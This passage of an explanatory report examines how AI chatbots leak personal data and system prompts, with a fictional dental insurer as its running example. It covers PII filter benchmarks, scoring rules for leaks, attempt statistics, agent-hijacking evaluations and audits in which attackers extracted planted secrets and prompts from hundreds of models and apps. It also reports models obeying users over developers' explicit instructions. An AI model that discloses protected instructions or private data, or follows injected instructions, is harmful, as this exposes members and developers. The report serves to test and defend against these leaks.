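| Email address | 89 | 89 | 33 | 89 | 61 | 37 |
| MAC address (identifies a device) | 92 | 92 | 1 | 73 | 13 | 0 |
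| IP address | 100 | 52 | 1 | 100 | 17 | 0 |
| Phone number | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 28 | 15 |
| Social security number | 50 | 13 | 0 | 50 | 23 | 0 |
| Date of birth | 65 | 10 | 22 | 65 | 20 | 64 |
| Name | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 34 | 100 |

The first column of results follows from the rules. The email rule looks for an "@", which every email address contains. The rule for social security numbers looks for hyphens and the phone rule for a plus sign, so both presumably missed numbers written without them. No rule covers names, and it is hard to see what a useful one would look for.

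Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning hides personal data from filters by putting it in altered contexts. That may explain why the judges miss data, but it does not seem to explain why the rules do. The rules also caught exactly 52 of 100 IP addresses in Llama's responses and in Mixtral's, so the misses probably depend on how the addresses were written.

GLiNER2 appears to be the best filter only if false alarms are ignored. DeepSeek-R1 repeated only one credit card number in 100 responses. GLiNER2 caught it, but its F1 score for credit cards was 0.020, which implies about 99 false alarms. That means it flagged every response, which guarantees perfect recall. Its scores for social security numbers, phone numbers, dates of birth and email addresses fit the same explanation. GLiNER2 did much better on o3's responses, where it caught all 24 social security numbers with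 about one false alarm.

The paper reports that the Opus judge has the highest recall of the filters, averaging 0.85 across the six models, compared with 0.56 for GLiNER2. But the paper's detailed counts give GLiNER2 an average of about 0.96. These counts are probably correct, because they reproduce the paper's main score, an F1 weighted by how harmful each type of data is.

That weighted score can also change a lot because of one missed item. It gives credit cards nine times the weight of names, and the Opus judge missed DeepSeek-R1's only card number. The judge scored 0.256, and would have scored about 0.50 if it had caught that number without false alarms. It would still have been a poor filter for DeepSeek-R1, because it missed every social security number, but it was almost perfect on Llama and Mixtral.

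The researchers conclude that no filter was best for every model, and the results support this. The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that a judge's capability matters, because the Opus judge also received longer instructions with examples. Both judges' instructions named the type of data to look for, help that a deployed filter would lack. While developing the judges, the researchers found that a judge can repeat text from its instructions and reveal more data, so they restricted its output to a fixed format.

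### Chats, tutoring and customer support

The rules' scores on DeepSeek-R1 imply no false alarms, but pattern-matching rules are far less precise on ordinary text. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) evaluates fixed rules on the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. From a hand-checked sample, it estimates that about 77 percent of the email matches were real, but only 22 percent of the phone number matches were, since many other things are also written as strings of digits.

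Numbers cause the same problem in conversations. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio on tutoring chats. It found up to 78 percent of the personal data, but its precision was only 0.23 to 0.25 because it mistook mathematics for identifiers. LLMs given instructions that explained the mathematical context did better. Dental claims are also full of procedure codes, amounts and dates, so Larkfield might have similar problems with a general-purpose tool.

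In OpenAI's own testing, Privacy Filter found 98 percent of the private tokens in a large synthetic test set, with a precision of 94 percent. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), an independent evaluation on 32 test sets, found much more variation. On English customer-support text, the filter's recall was 84 percent and its precision was 46 percent. Its F1 score on that text was 0.98 for email addresses, 0.92 for phone numbers, 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. Presidio's overall F1 score on the same text was 0.43, compared with 0.60 for Privacy Filter.

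Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. Uppala counted a detection as correct only if it began and ended at the exact character, so a filter that masked a street but left out the house number got no credit. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) scored Privacy Filter at 0.17 when the boundaries had to match and 0.51 when any overlap with the right label was enough.

For a company, the more useful result in REDACT concerns which data the filters miss. The researchers, from the software company ServiceNow, tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records, including emails, support tickets and chat transcripts. They separated out the most sensitive information, such as religion, criminal offences, medical conditions and dates of birth:

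| Detector | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% |
| GLiNER | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |

"Allergic to penicillin" has no special format and names nobody, so pattern matching and name recognition have little to detect. Presidio also found only 2 percent of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 percent. Vats and colleagues warn that the LLMs may have benefited from synthetic text that states religion or illness unusually clearly. Staff at a dental insurer might write "pt on thinners, see ortho re bleed", which is harder to recognize as health information.

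Secrets such as passwords and access keys are hard to detect for a different reason, because software contains many other random-looking strings. On a collection of program code, Privacy Filter found 96.5 percent of the secret tokens, but a quarter of the tokens it flagged were not secret. In short synthetic sentences, it found 71 percent of secrets when a phrase such as "my password is" came first, and 36 percent without such a clue. Recall also fell as OpenAI's researchers put more unrelated text between a clue and the private value, as may happen in a long chat.

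### Languages other than English

Cisco's detector found 97 to 100 percent of clearly labelled card, social security and tax numbers in English and five other European languages, but only 65 percent in both Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's GLiNER model found 66 percent in English and 41 percent in Hindi. Even numbers with a recognisable format are therefore harder to find when the words around them are in a less familiar language.

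Reported results for Privacy Filter on non-Latin scripts conflict. De Bourcy and colleagues report that it found 86 percent of the private data in synthetic Arabic text and 89 percent in Russian. Uppala reports F1 scores of 0.04 for Farsi, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.03 for Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic. Uppala advises against using the filter for non-Latin scripts.

The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. Uppala's multilingual test covered only people's names in encyclopedic and news text, where many of them are probably public figures. OpenAI designed the filter to find private individuals and leave public ones alone. That would lower the score in every language, which is consistent with the English score of only 0.40. Script doesn't fully explain the differences either, because Italian and Portuguese, which use the Latin alphabet as English does, scored 0.05 and 0.07,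 while Hindi scored 0.27. A company with Ukrainian customers still has good reason to run its own test, since neither study shows how the filter would do on Ukrainian support chats.

### What better detection cannot settle

Even a perfect detector would treat Daniel's session and Maya's the same way, although under contextual integrity, showing Daniel's name is appropriate in only one of them.

Training can teach a filter some rules about whose data to protect. In one collection of medical and legal questions, only the questioner's own details count as private. Privacy Filter initially had a precision of 41 percent on it, partly because it also marked other people's details. After training on a tenth of the collection's training examples, its precision was 96 percent. But the text in that collection shows who is asking, and Larkfield would have to get that information from its login system.

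Even with that information, a filter would have to judge what the task requires. If Maya asks which dentist treated her, the reply needs the dentist's name but not her home address. *PII-Bench* (Shen, 2026) found that current models detect personal data adequately but struggle to decide which data is relevant to a user's question, especially when the text involves several people.

Some private information is also spread across details that no filter would normally flag, like the chatbot's separate remarks about the teacher with an implant. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues*, by Lee, Park and Son, studies conversations in which such details could together identify a person. A filter could keep track of these details, but it would also need to estimate what the reader already knows.

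## When does a reply count as a leak, and how many attempts are enough?

Whether a reply counts as a leak depends on the test's scoring rule, and the same reply can be a leak under one reasonable rule but not under another. The number of attempts needed depends on how low a leak rate the tester wants to establish. For example, 300 independent attempts without a leak are still consistent with a leak rate of about 1 percent.

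### One paraphrased reply under six scoring rules

Suppose Larkfield's system prompt contains the sentence "Larkfield pays claims under $400 without human review." Maya asks why the payment for her cleaning came so quickly, and the chatbot answers, "Anything below $400 goes straight through, with nobody here checking it." The reply reveals the rule but shares only the term "$400" with the original sentence.

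| Scoring rule | What it checks | Result for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the protected sentence appears word for word | No leak |
| Partial match | Whether a chosen fragment appears, here "$400" | Leak |
| Word overlap | How many of the sentence's eight words appear in the same order | One of eight, so no leak at any strict threshold |
| Similarity of meaning | How close the embeddings of the two texts are | Depends on the threshold |
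| LLM judge | Whether the reply discloses the rule, under written instructions | Depends on the instructions |
| Human review | Whether a person considers it a leak | Leak, if the reviewer knows that the rule is internal |

Partial matching works here because the tester chose a good fragment, but it would also flag "Your deductible is $400." A longer list of phrases helps only with wordings someone has thought of. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of how AI agents pass information to one another, used a list built by hand-labelling all 144 outputs of one experiment. The list was accurate on those outputs by construction but could miss other wordings, so the researchers added an LLM judge. It labels each output as an exact disclosure, a paraphrase, an inference about the general category of information, or no disclosure.

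ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the protected text, which gives 1/8, or 0.125, for Maya's reply. *PSM* (2025), a paper on protecting system prompts, counts a leak when this score exceeds 0.9. If the protected text were a whole prompt of 200 words, a reply that quoted only the $400 sentence word for word would score 8/200, or 0.04. The threshold works for testing whether someone can copy the whole prompt, but it misses a leak of one important rule.

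The LLM judge in *PSM* has a similar gap. It is told to score 0 when the extracted text does not fully preserve the meaning of the original prompt, so one rule from a long prompt would probably score 0. The judge's instructions in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025), a paper on saving memory when running models, also count a reply as a leak if it discloses only part of the protected instructions or gives their substance. Under those instructions, Maya's reply should count as a leak. Two papers that both report results from "an LLM judge" can therefore be using different definitions of a leak.

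Similarity scores are also easy to misread. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports four measures of how well one defence protected system prompts. On one dataset, exact match was 0.00 and substring match 0.01, but ROUGE-L was 0.27 and similarity of meaning 0.33. The last two scores don't mean that a third of the prompts leaked, because any two texts on related subjects share some words and meaning. A tester therefore needs scores for harmless replies as a baseline. Similarity can also be high when the facts are wrong. For example, "Anything below $400 needs a manager's approval" might score about as well as the true reply.

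None of the automatic rules in the table checks who is reading the reply. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of AI agents in conversation, handles this in two steps. One LLM finds which stored details a conversation reveals, fully or in part, and another decides whether revealing each one was appropriate. At Larkfield, the second step would work only if the LLM were given the identity of the signed-in user.

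### Exact match and an LLM judge on the same replies

For the privacy part of SSP-Bench, Deniz and colleagues supplemented exact matching with an LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b. The judge scored every reply for exact, paraphrased and inferred disclosures. The two methods gave the same label to 94.3 percent of replies.

They also ranked the 24 models similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.862. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The two rankings put 19 of the 276 pairs of models in opposite orders. Five of those pairs included Claude Haiku 4.5, which came first under exact match and sixth under the judge. Its safe rate, the share of prompts on which it withheld the details, was 53.9 percent under exact match and 44.4 percent under the judge. A company that used the ranking to pick the safest model would therefore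 have picked a different one depending on the scoring method.

Claude Haiku 4.5's measured leak rate fell under exact match because the model often reformatted the details. In one example, the protected phone number was a plain string of ten digits, and the model's reply added dashes. Exact match found no leak, even though the reply revealed the full number. Removing punctuation from both texts before comparing them would fix this case, but it would not help with a date written out in words.

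The two methods also disagreed about a reply in which Qwen3.5-27B listed names in its visible reasoning but not in its final answer. Exact match counted the reply as a leak, but the judge did not. Testers should score whatever text the user receives and check separately whether the logs contain the rest.

On average, exact match found leaks in 66.6 percent of replies and the judge found them in 64.8 percent, even though Deniz and colleagues describe exact match as a lower bound on leakage. Reasoning text explains some of the difference. Exact match also counts a reply as a leak if it discloses only some of the details, and the judge may not have counted such replies.

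The judge was also one of the 24 models, and its safe rate rose by 7 points when it did the scoring. Several other models that write out their reasoning gained about as much, so the rise is not necessarily favouritism. Human reviewers checked samples from the safety test but not from the privacy test, so the 94.3 percent figure measures how often two automatic methods agree, not how often either is right.

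### How far do people agree?

Human review is the usual standard for checking an LLM judge, but people disagree about privacy too. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations for *PrivacyAlign* from 599 people, who marked whether AI assistants' emails, posts and other actions leaked sensitive information. Two people gave the same label 78.4 percent of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56. Some of this disagreement must come from carelessness, but some comes from real differences over norms, such as whether Maya's husband may see what her visit cost.

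Four recent LLM judges agreed with one another less than the people did, with an average kappa of 0.47. This rose to 0.71 when the judges saw human annotations of two other replies to the same task. Judges that read the same opinions would probably agree more even if the opinions were wrong, so agreement with careful labels is a better test. On 60 replies that the researchers labelled themselves, the judges' average kappa with those labels rose from 0.45 without annotations to 0.54 with annotations of the other reply to the same task. The annotators' majority view reached 0.62. Sixty replies is a small sample, but the result suggests that a company using an LLM judge should have people label some of its own chatbot's replies and give the judge those labels.

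LLMs seem better at estimating how private people in general consider a text than how private any one person does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), 13 LLMs and 677 people rated how private 250 texts were, and the models approximated the overall human view but not individual views. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small model for the same job. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.74 against the average human rating and 0.51 against individual ratings, while people scored 0.54 against each other. Both papers concern how sensitive a text seems, and a judge could assess that well but still fail to detect that a claim note belongs to another member.

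### An evaluator that gathers evidence

In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) have an LLM investigate a reply before judging it. The LLM makes an initial assessment and then chooses from 33 tools, including guard models, personal data detectors and programs that decode transformed text. It can also send another LLM module specific privacy questions about the reply, and a separate module examines why the tools disagree. The evaluator returns its verdict with the supporting evidence, so a person can check how it reached that verdict.

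The researchers compared evaluators with human labels on 350 replies:

| Evaluator | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 12 guard models | 50.7% | −0.02 |
| Best single guard model | 69.2% | 0.34 |
| Majority of 5 LLM judges | 70.4% | 0.34 |
| Best single LLM judge (Qwen3-8B) | 80.3% | 0.60 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw, using Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | 0.63 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw, using Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.4% | 0.71 |

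People had labelled 218 of the 350 replies as disclosures, so an evaluator that always answered "disclosure" would have agreed with them 62 percent of the time. Most guard models agreed less often. This fits the earlier finding that many guards have no suitable category for privacy, and is a good reason not to use a moderation model to score a leak test.

There is little evidence that the investigation itself improves verdicts. With Qwen3.5-27B, PrivacyEvalClaw beat a single pass of the much smaller Qwen3-8B by less than one percentage point, or about three replies. The gain was larger with Qwen3.6-Plus, but the comparison with human labels does not include that model without the tools.

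In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4-mini rated PrivacyEvalClaw's full output above that of a judge without tools 83 percent of the time, largely because of the evidence PrivacyEvalClaw had gathered. But on outcome quality alone, a version without the guard models won 34 percent of comparisons and lost 24 percent. The method produces a better record of its reasoning, which has some value in an audit, but it isn't clearly more accurate.

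Scoring each reply with the evaluator also cost about 2.6 cents, roughly 15 times as much as a single pass by a judge without tools. A tester could save money by using it only where cheaper scorers disagree. Nakka and colleagues also warn that the evaluator may lack evidence when a reply uses an encoding it has no decoder for.

### Invented leaks

A model can invent a convincing secret, and a scorer that doesn't know the true value may count it as a leak. This may have happened in PrivacyEvalClaw's own test, where the replies concerned people named in a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. Nakka and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the collection did not contain these people's private details. The models may have known some of the details from elsewhere, but many of the "disclosures" could be made-up numbers. The agreement figures therefore measure how well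 an evaluator recognises replies that a person would judge to be disclosures.

An evaluator can also report a leak that didn't happen. One reply consisted of encoded text, which a guard model incorrectly decoded as "123456789", which resembles a taxpayer number. A decoding program showed that the text was "Aladdin:open sesame", a stock example from web documentation.

Invented system prompts are harder to spot because so many real ones are alike. "You are a helpful assistant for a dental insurer. Be polite and protect members' privacy" could be part of Larkfield's prompt, but a model with no system prompt could easily produce it too. *PromptKeeper* (2024) describes a statistical test that compares how likely a reply is if it reflects the prompt with how likely it is if the model has no prompt. Advice to be polite is likely either way, but a $400 threshold is very unlikely without the prompt.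 The developer can run such a test, but an outsider has to rely on weaker signs, such as whether separate attempts return the same text.

An invented record can still do harm. If Larkfield's chatbot tells Maya that Daniel missed a payment when he didn't, it has spread a falsehood about him. Larkfield needs to fix that, but stricter access controls on the claims database would not help.

A planted secret, or canary, removes most of this doubt. Larkfield could add a fictional member to its database, with a random code in the claim note. If the code appears in Maya's session, the chatbot has leaked the note, provided that Maya did not type the code herself. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, show why the scorer needs the true value. They trained models on fictional 16-character codes and collected 26,854 replies. Of these, 11,400 contained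 a string in the right format, but in 4,974 of them it was not the code under test. A detector that checked only the format would have been wrong about 44 percent of its alarms. (Some of the wrong strings could have been codes planted for other tests on the same model.)

However, planted secrets may not behave like real data. A random code is hard to paraphrase, so a test that looks only for the code is weak evidence of whether the chatbot would reword a note on Daniel's finances. A model might also be less likely to reveal something labelled "secret access code" than an ordinary remark about a late payment. In an application with retrieval, a code on its own would rarely match a member's question, so the search might never select it. A planted record should therefore look like a real claim note, with an invented name, treatment and payment history as well as the code. The tester can then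 search for the code automatically and have a judge look for the other details.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of producing a leak, and that one attempt does not affect another. The chance that a single attempt does not leak is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* attempts all pass without a leak is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

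1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 2 percent chance per attempt and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

| Chance of a leak per attempt | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 99.8% |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the leak rate when a test finds no leaks. If the true rate were 1 percent, 300 attempts would all pass about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Higher rates would make this even less likely, so 300 attempts without a leak put the rate below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit. To get below 0.1 percent, Larkfield would need about 3,000 attempts without a leak. If its chatbot handled 100,000 similar conversations a month, a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean about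 100 leaks a month.

### Why real attempts are rarely independent

A model that always picks its most likely next word should give the same reply to the same message, so sending a message 50 times counts as one attempt. When Feng and Stiller ran their tests twice in this mode, one prompt at a time and in the same order, every output was identical. Some results changed when they processed the prompts in groups of eight instead. Of the 2,658 combinations of prompt and secret that leaked in at least one of the two setups, 342 leaked in only one. A test is therefore most informative if it runs the model the same way the live application does.

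Many chatbots add randomness to their replies, but repeated attempts can still be far from independent. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot leaks on 2 percent of attempts overall. If every question has a 2 percent risk each time, asking one question 50 times gives a 64 percent chance of at least one leak, as in the table. But if one of 50 questions always leaks and the other 49 never do, asking a randomly chosen question 50 times gives only a 2 percent chance. Asking each of the 50 questions once is certain to find the leak.

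*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether malicious instructions hidden in data could make an AI agent carry out five tasks that its user had not requested. The agent used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57 percent on one try and 80 percent over 25 tries, so a test with one try per task would have considerably understated the risk. If every try on every task had had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the rate over 25 tries would have been close to 100 percent. But success rates varied widely between tasks, and repetition adds few successes on a task where the attack almost never works.

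A persistent person can also learn from a refusal and change the question, which a fixed set of test prompts cannot do. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the same model on one set of tasks and tried them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing one. A developer who had run only the existing attacks would have thought the agent fairly safe.

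Feng and Stiller found a similar pattern with planted secrets. A program that kept revising its prompts recovered about 18 percent of the secrets within 16 attempts and 49 percent within 256. The program was guided by a score based on how much of the secret each reply contained, which a real attacker would not have.

Public test sets can also become less useful over time, because later models may have seen them in training. GPT-4o withheld personal details in 91.1 percent of cases on an older, fixed set of privacy tests, but in only 47.0 percent on SSP-Bench's newly generated prompts. The tasks also differ, so the gap does not show how much of the older score came from the model having seen the tests in training.

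### Testing every prompt on a list

Feng and Stiller also measured directly how much a limited test misses. They wrote 4,096 prompts for each planted secret and ran all of them on 48 combinations of model and secret. Thirty of the combinations leaked at least once. A tester who ran 256 of the prompts, chosen at random, would on average find no leak in 41 percent of those 30. The main reason is that leaks were often rare, with 13 of the combinations leaking on seven prompts or fewer. If only one of the 4,096 prompts causes a leak, a tester would have to run 3,892 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

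If all 256 random prompts had passed, the tester could say with 95 percent confidence only that no more than 46 of the 4,096 leaked. That is about 1.1 percent, close to 3 divided by 256.

Even a test that runs every prompt on a list covers only those prompts. The program that revised its prompts recovered one secret from a model that had passed all 4,096 when run one at a time, although both the prompts and the way the model ran were different. These models had learned the secrets in training, so the percentages do not carry over to an application like Larkfield's, where private text arrives through retrieval and tools. The limit on coverage still applies, because members can type any message into a support chatbot and a list of prompts can include only a tiny fraction of them.

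### What is the leak rate a share of?

Suppose a software company runs Larkfield's chatbot for five insurers, with a separate installation for each. A tester plants 20 records in each installation and holds 200 conversations with each one. Thirty conversations leak, all in the same installation, and together they expose 12 different records.

| Leak rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 30 of 1,000 conversations | 3% |
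| Per system | 1 of 5 installations | 20% |
| Per protected item | 12 of 100 records | 12% |

All three figures are correct. The rate per attempt helps estimate how often leaks will occur, if the test conversations resemble real ones. The rate per system suggests that one installation has a fault that the others lack. The rate per item measures how much of the protected data leaked.

The leak rate per item tends to grow with use, because an item that has leaked once stays leaked. *It Takes Two* (2026) tracked the share of protected personal attributes that a small model had ever disclosed inappropriately, and this share reached about 26 percent after 48 tasks. *Loose Lips* similarly counts a detail as leaked if it appears anywhere in a conversation. *HEAMS* (2026), which evaluates the memory systems of AI agents, reports both the share of forbidden values revealed and the share of tasks that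 revealed at least one. A task that reveals one of ten forbidden values counts as 10 percent by the first measure and as a full failure by the second.

A model can also achieve a low leak rate by saying very little. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini leaked in fewer responses than Claude Opus 4.7 (28.1 versus 34.1 percent) but more often left out information that the task needed (36.8 versus 10.8 percent). Claude Opus 4.7 had the larger share of responses with neither fault (57.9 versus 44.9 percent). *HEAMS* also accounts for this, using a separate judge to check for missing information.

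None of these rates shows how serious the leaks were. CAISI's average of 57 percent gave equal weight to sending a harmless email and to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends examining each task separately, since a rare success can matter more than a frequent one. If frequency and severity are combined into one weighted score, a single miss can change it sharply. The score of the filter for reasoning text roughly halved because it missed one credit card number. If Larkfield's test found 20 replies that revealed the chatbot's instructions on tone and one that revealed a stranger's medical note, a report should list them separately, and Larkfield should fix the medical leak first.

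## How is disclosure of the system prompt tested, and how common is it?

Testers plant a secret in the system prompt, compare replies with a prompt they already have, or question finished applications whose prompts they have never seen. In two large studies from 2026, more than 80 percent of the models or applications disclosed protected text at least once.

### Three test designs

Suppose three testers want to know whether Larkfield's chatbot would disclose its system prompt, which contains instructions on tone, a rule about members' own claims and a mention of the $400 threshold.

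A tester who works for Larkfield adds a random code to a copy of the system prompt, tells the model to keep it private, and searches the replies for the code. A match proves that text from the prompt reached the user, but the chatbot might still withhold the $400 rule. If there is no match, the chatbot may still have paraphrased that rule.

Her colleague leaves the prompt as it is and scores each reply by how much of the prompt it reproduces. He can see which parts leaked, and a suitable scoring rule can also catch paraphrases. His result depends heavily on that rule, as the $400 example showed. Researchers using this design often take prompts from public collections, and a model may have learned some of those in training.

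The third tester is an outsider who has only the chat window. When the chatbot produces something that looks like a system prompt, he has to judge whether it is the real one. His advantage is that he tests the application members use, including any rails. The two insiders could also test the live application, but many published tests with planted secrets or known prompts use a bare model.

### A planted code in 363 models

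*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), published in November, describes an audit called NEVAN. The three researchers, at the University of Campinas in Brazil, took their models from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface. Removing duplicates left 363 models, and the researchers fixed the list on October 6, 2026. It includes products of the leading laboratories, cheap open-weight models and models tuned for role-play. The comparable earlier studies they cite covered between two and ten models each.

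Every model received the same short system prompt, which contained a random code of 16 letters and digits and an instruction never to reveal the code to anyone in any form. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then tried to obtain the code through chat messages. A person steered the agent for most of the campaign, but it obtained the code from 59 more models while working alone for about five and a half hours.

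The software connecting the agent to the models recorded every exchange. It removed the code from each reply before the agent saw it, so the agent learned that it had succeeded but could not carry the code into another conversation. A model counted as "captured" once the exact code appeared in any of its replies, and the agent then concentrated on the remaining models.

| Outcome | Models | Share of the list |
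|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the code at least once | 296 | 81.5% |
| Answered, but had not disclosed it when the test ended ("pending") | 50 | 13.8% |
| Discarded, for example because the model was no longer available | 17 | 4.7% |

Excluding the discarded models, 296 of 346 (85.5 percent) disclosed the code. The agent also obtained it from four models released after the researchers had fixed the list, and they report those four separately.

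The 81.5 percent is the share of models that disclosed the code at least once, so it is a poor measure of the risk in a single attempt. A model that disclosed the code in its first reply counts the same as one that did so once after many refusals. The 50 pending models had gone through more kinds of attempt than the others, which suggests that they follow the developer's instructions more reliably. But Serpa and colleagues do not call them secure, because failed attempts do not show that every attempt would fail. A more capable agent might have obtained the code from some of them.

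The figure also weights every model equally, whether it is an obscure role-play model or one that thousands of companies use, so it does not estimate what share of chatbots in use would leak. Better-known models failed too. The agent obtained the code from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller Gemini 2.5 models, which are no longer new but were still available on OpenRouter.

The researchers tested the models without any external rails. A simple rail that searched each reply for the code and blocked any match would have stopped every capture in the table, because a capture required the exact code. The agent would then have had to look for replies that disclosed the code in altered form, which did not count as captures in NEVAN. The audit therefore cannot provide a leak rate for guarded applications.

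The 16-character code was also meaningless. Serpa and colleagues note that leaking it would be far more serious if the prompt described it as the key to a customer database, and that a model might then protect it differently. Each capture still shows that a model followed a user's request over the developer's explicit instruction at least once. Larkfield relies on this kind of instruction to protect its members' records.

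### What a second message added in 2024

Even in tests of older models, the tester's effort mattered a great deal. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) at Salesforce gave each of ten models a prompt that combined task instructions with two short documents on news, finance, law or medicine. They tried to obtain this material with one message and then with a follow-up. They counted a reply as a leak if it scored at least 0.9 on ROUGE-L recall against either the instructions or the documents.

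On average, 17.7 percent of first messages and 86.2 percent of follow-ups produced a leak. In a one-message test, GPT-4 would have ranked as the safest of the ten models, with a leak rate of 1.6 percent. After the follow-up, its rate rose to 99.9 percent, level with Claude 1.3 for the highest of the ten.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared their scoring with human labels on a small sample. The scoring caught every leak that people found, but only 64 percent of the leaks it flagged on first messages were real, compared with 96 percent on follow-ups. If that sample was typical, the true leak rates were nearer 11 percent on first messages and 83 percent on follow-ups, a steeper increase than in the headline figures.

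The researchers scored instructions and documents separately, so they could also see which had leaked. Among the seven proprietary models, 68 percent of replies to the follow-up disclosed both. A test that looked only for the instructions would have missed the leaked documents. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

### 1,200 deployed applications

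Yang, Zeng and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China tested finished applications in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026). They chose 200 applications of differing popularity, function and category on each of six platforms where people build and share chatbots: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent each application a set of queries that others had published, and repeated every query ten times.

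The researchers had no copies of the prompts, so where they could reach the developer, they asked whether the text was the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted a suspected prompt as a leak only if at least seven of ten repeats of a query returned text with the same meaning and two researchers, reviewing the logs separately, both judged it a leak.

| Platform (the study hides the names) | Applications that leaked, of 200 | Leak rate per application |
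|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |
| All six | 1,064 of 1,200 | 88.7% |

An application counted as disclosing its prompt if just one query succeeded, so these rates are also higher than a rate per attempt would be. The seven-of-ten rule lowers the rates. If a prompt appeared in only three of ten repeats and the researchers couldn't reach the developer, they did not count it, although a real user would have needed only one of those three replies to see it.

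The overall figure of 88.7 percent and NEVAN's 81.5 percent measure different things. Yang's team tested publicly available applications with whatever filters the platforms had in place, and many of the prompts contained no request for secrecy. Serpa and colleagues tested bare models that were strictly instructed to protect a code. A closer comparison is a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, cited by Serpa and colleagues, which found that 92.2 percent of 14,904 custom GPTs, chatbots that people build on OpenAI's platform, were vulnerable to disclosing their prompts.

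Most of the leaked prompts contained instructions and little else. The next table shows numbers of applications, calculated from the percentages that Yang and colleagues report.

| What the leaked prompt exposed | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The application's task and working rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflows, such as which tools it calls and with what inputs | 5.1% | 54 |
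| Content from a private knowledge base | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal details, such as a home address | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for defending the underlying model | 0.8% | 9 |

One popular travel planner had a key for the Chinese map service Amap in its prompt. Anyone with the key could have used the service at the developer's expense, and the developer cancelled it after hearing from the researchers. Leaking a working key is far more serious than leaking a prompt's wording, but the category of access secrets also covers private service addresses and system identifiers, so the 17 applications may not all have exposed a key that would work elsewhere.

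### Did instructions against disclosure help?

About 52 percent of the applications that leaked their system prompt had instructed the model not to disclose it. That figure alone does not show that such instructions are useless, because the researchers could read only the leaked prompts and could not tell how many of the 136 applications that did not leak had a similar instruction.

Of the 1,064 applications that leaked their system prompt, 52 percent (about 553) had an instruction not to disclose it. Even if all 136 applications that did not leak also had one, 80 percent of the applications with an instruction (553 of 689) would still have leaked. An instruction might protect against a casual question, but the developers of these applications could not rely on it against the queries in the study.

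To explain why such instructions fail, Yang and colleagues looked inside three small open-weight models. When a model writes a token, it assigns an attention weight to each earlier token, which determines how much information it takes from that token. The researchers compared the average weight on the instruction against disclosure (*A*<sub>def</sub>) with the average weight on the user's query (*A*<sub>adv</sub>):

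*A*<sub>def</sub> / (*A*<sub>def</sub> + *A*<sub>adv</sub>)

A ratio below one half means the query received more attention than the instruction. The test for each model covered every combination of 10 system prompts, 200 queries and 100 instructions, or 200,000 cases. The ratio tended to be lower in replies that leaked than in refusals, and this difference appeared at the first token.

The instruction and the query have almost equal scores before the model converts those scores into attention weights. The conversion is exponential, so a small lead in score becomes a large lead in attention. This plausibly explains how a model comes to ignore a clear instruction, but the measurements show only that low attention to the instruction and leaks occur together. The models tested were 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which are older and smaller than many models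 companies now use.

### How certain are the unconfirmed leaks?

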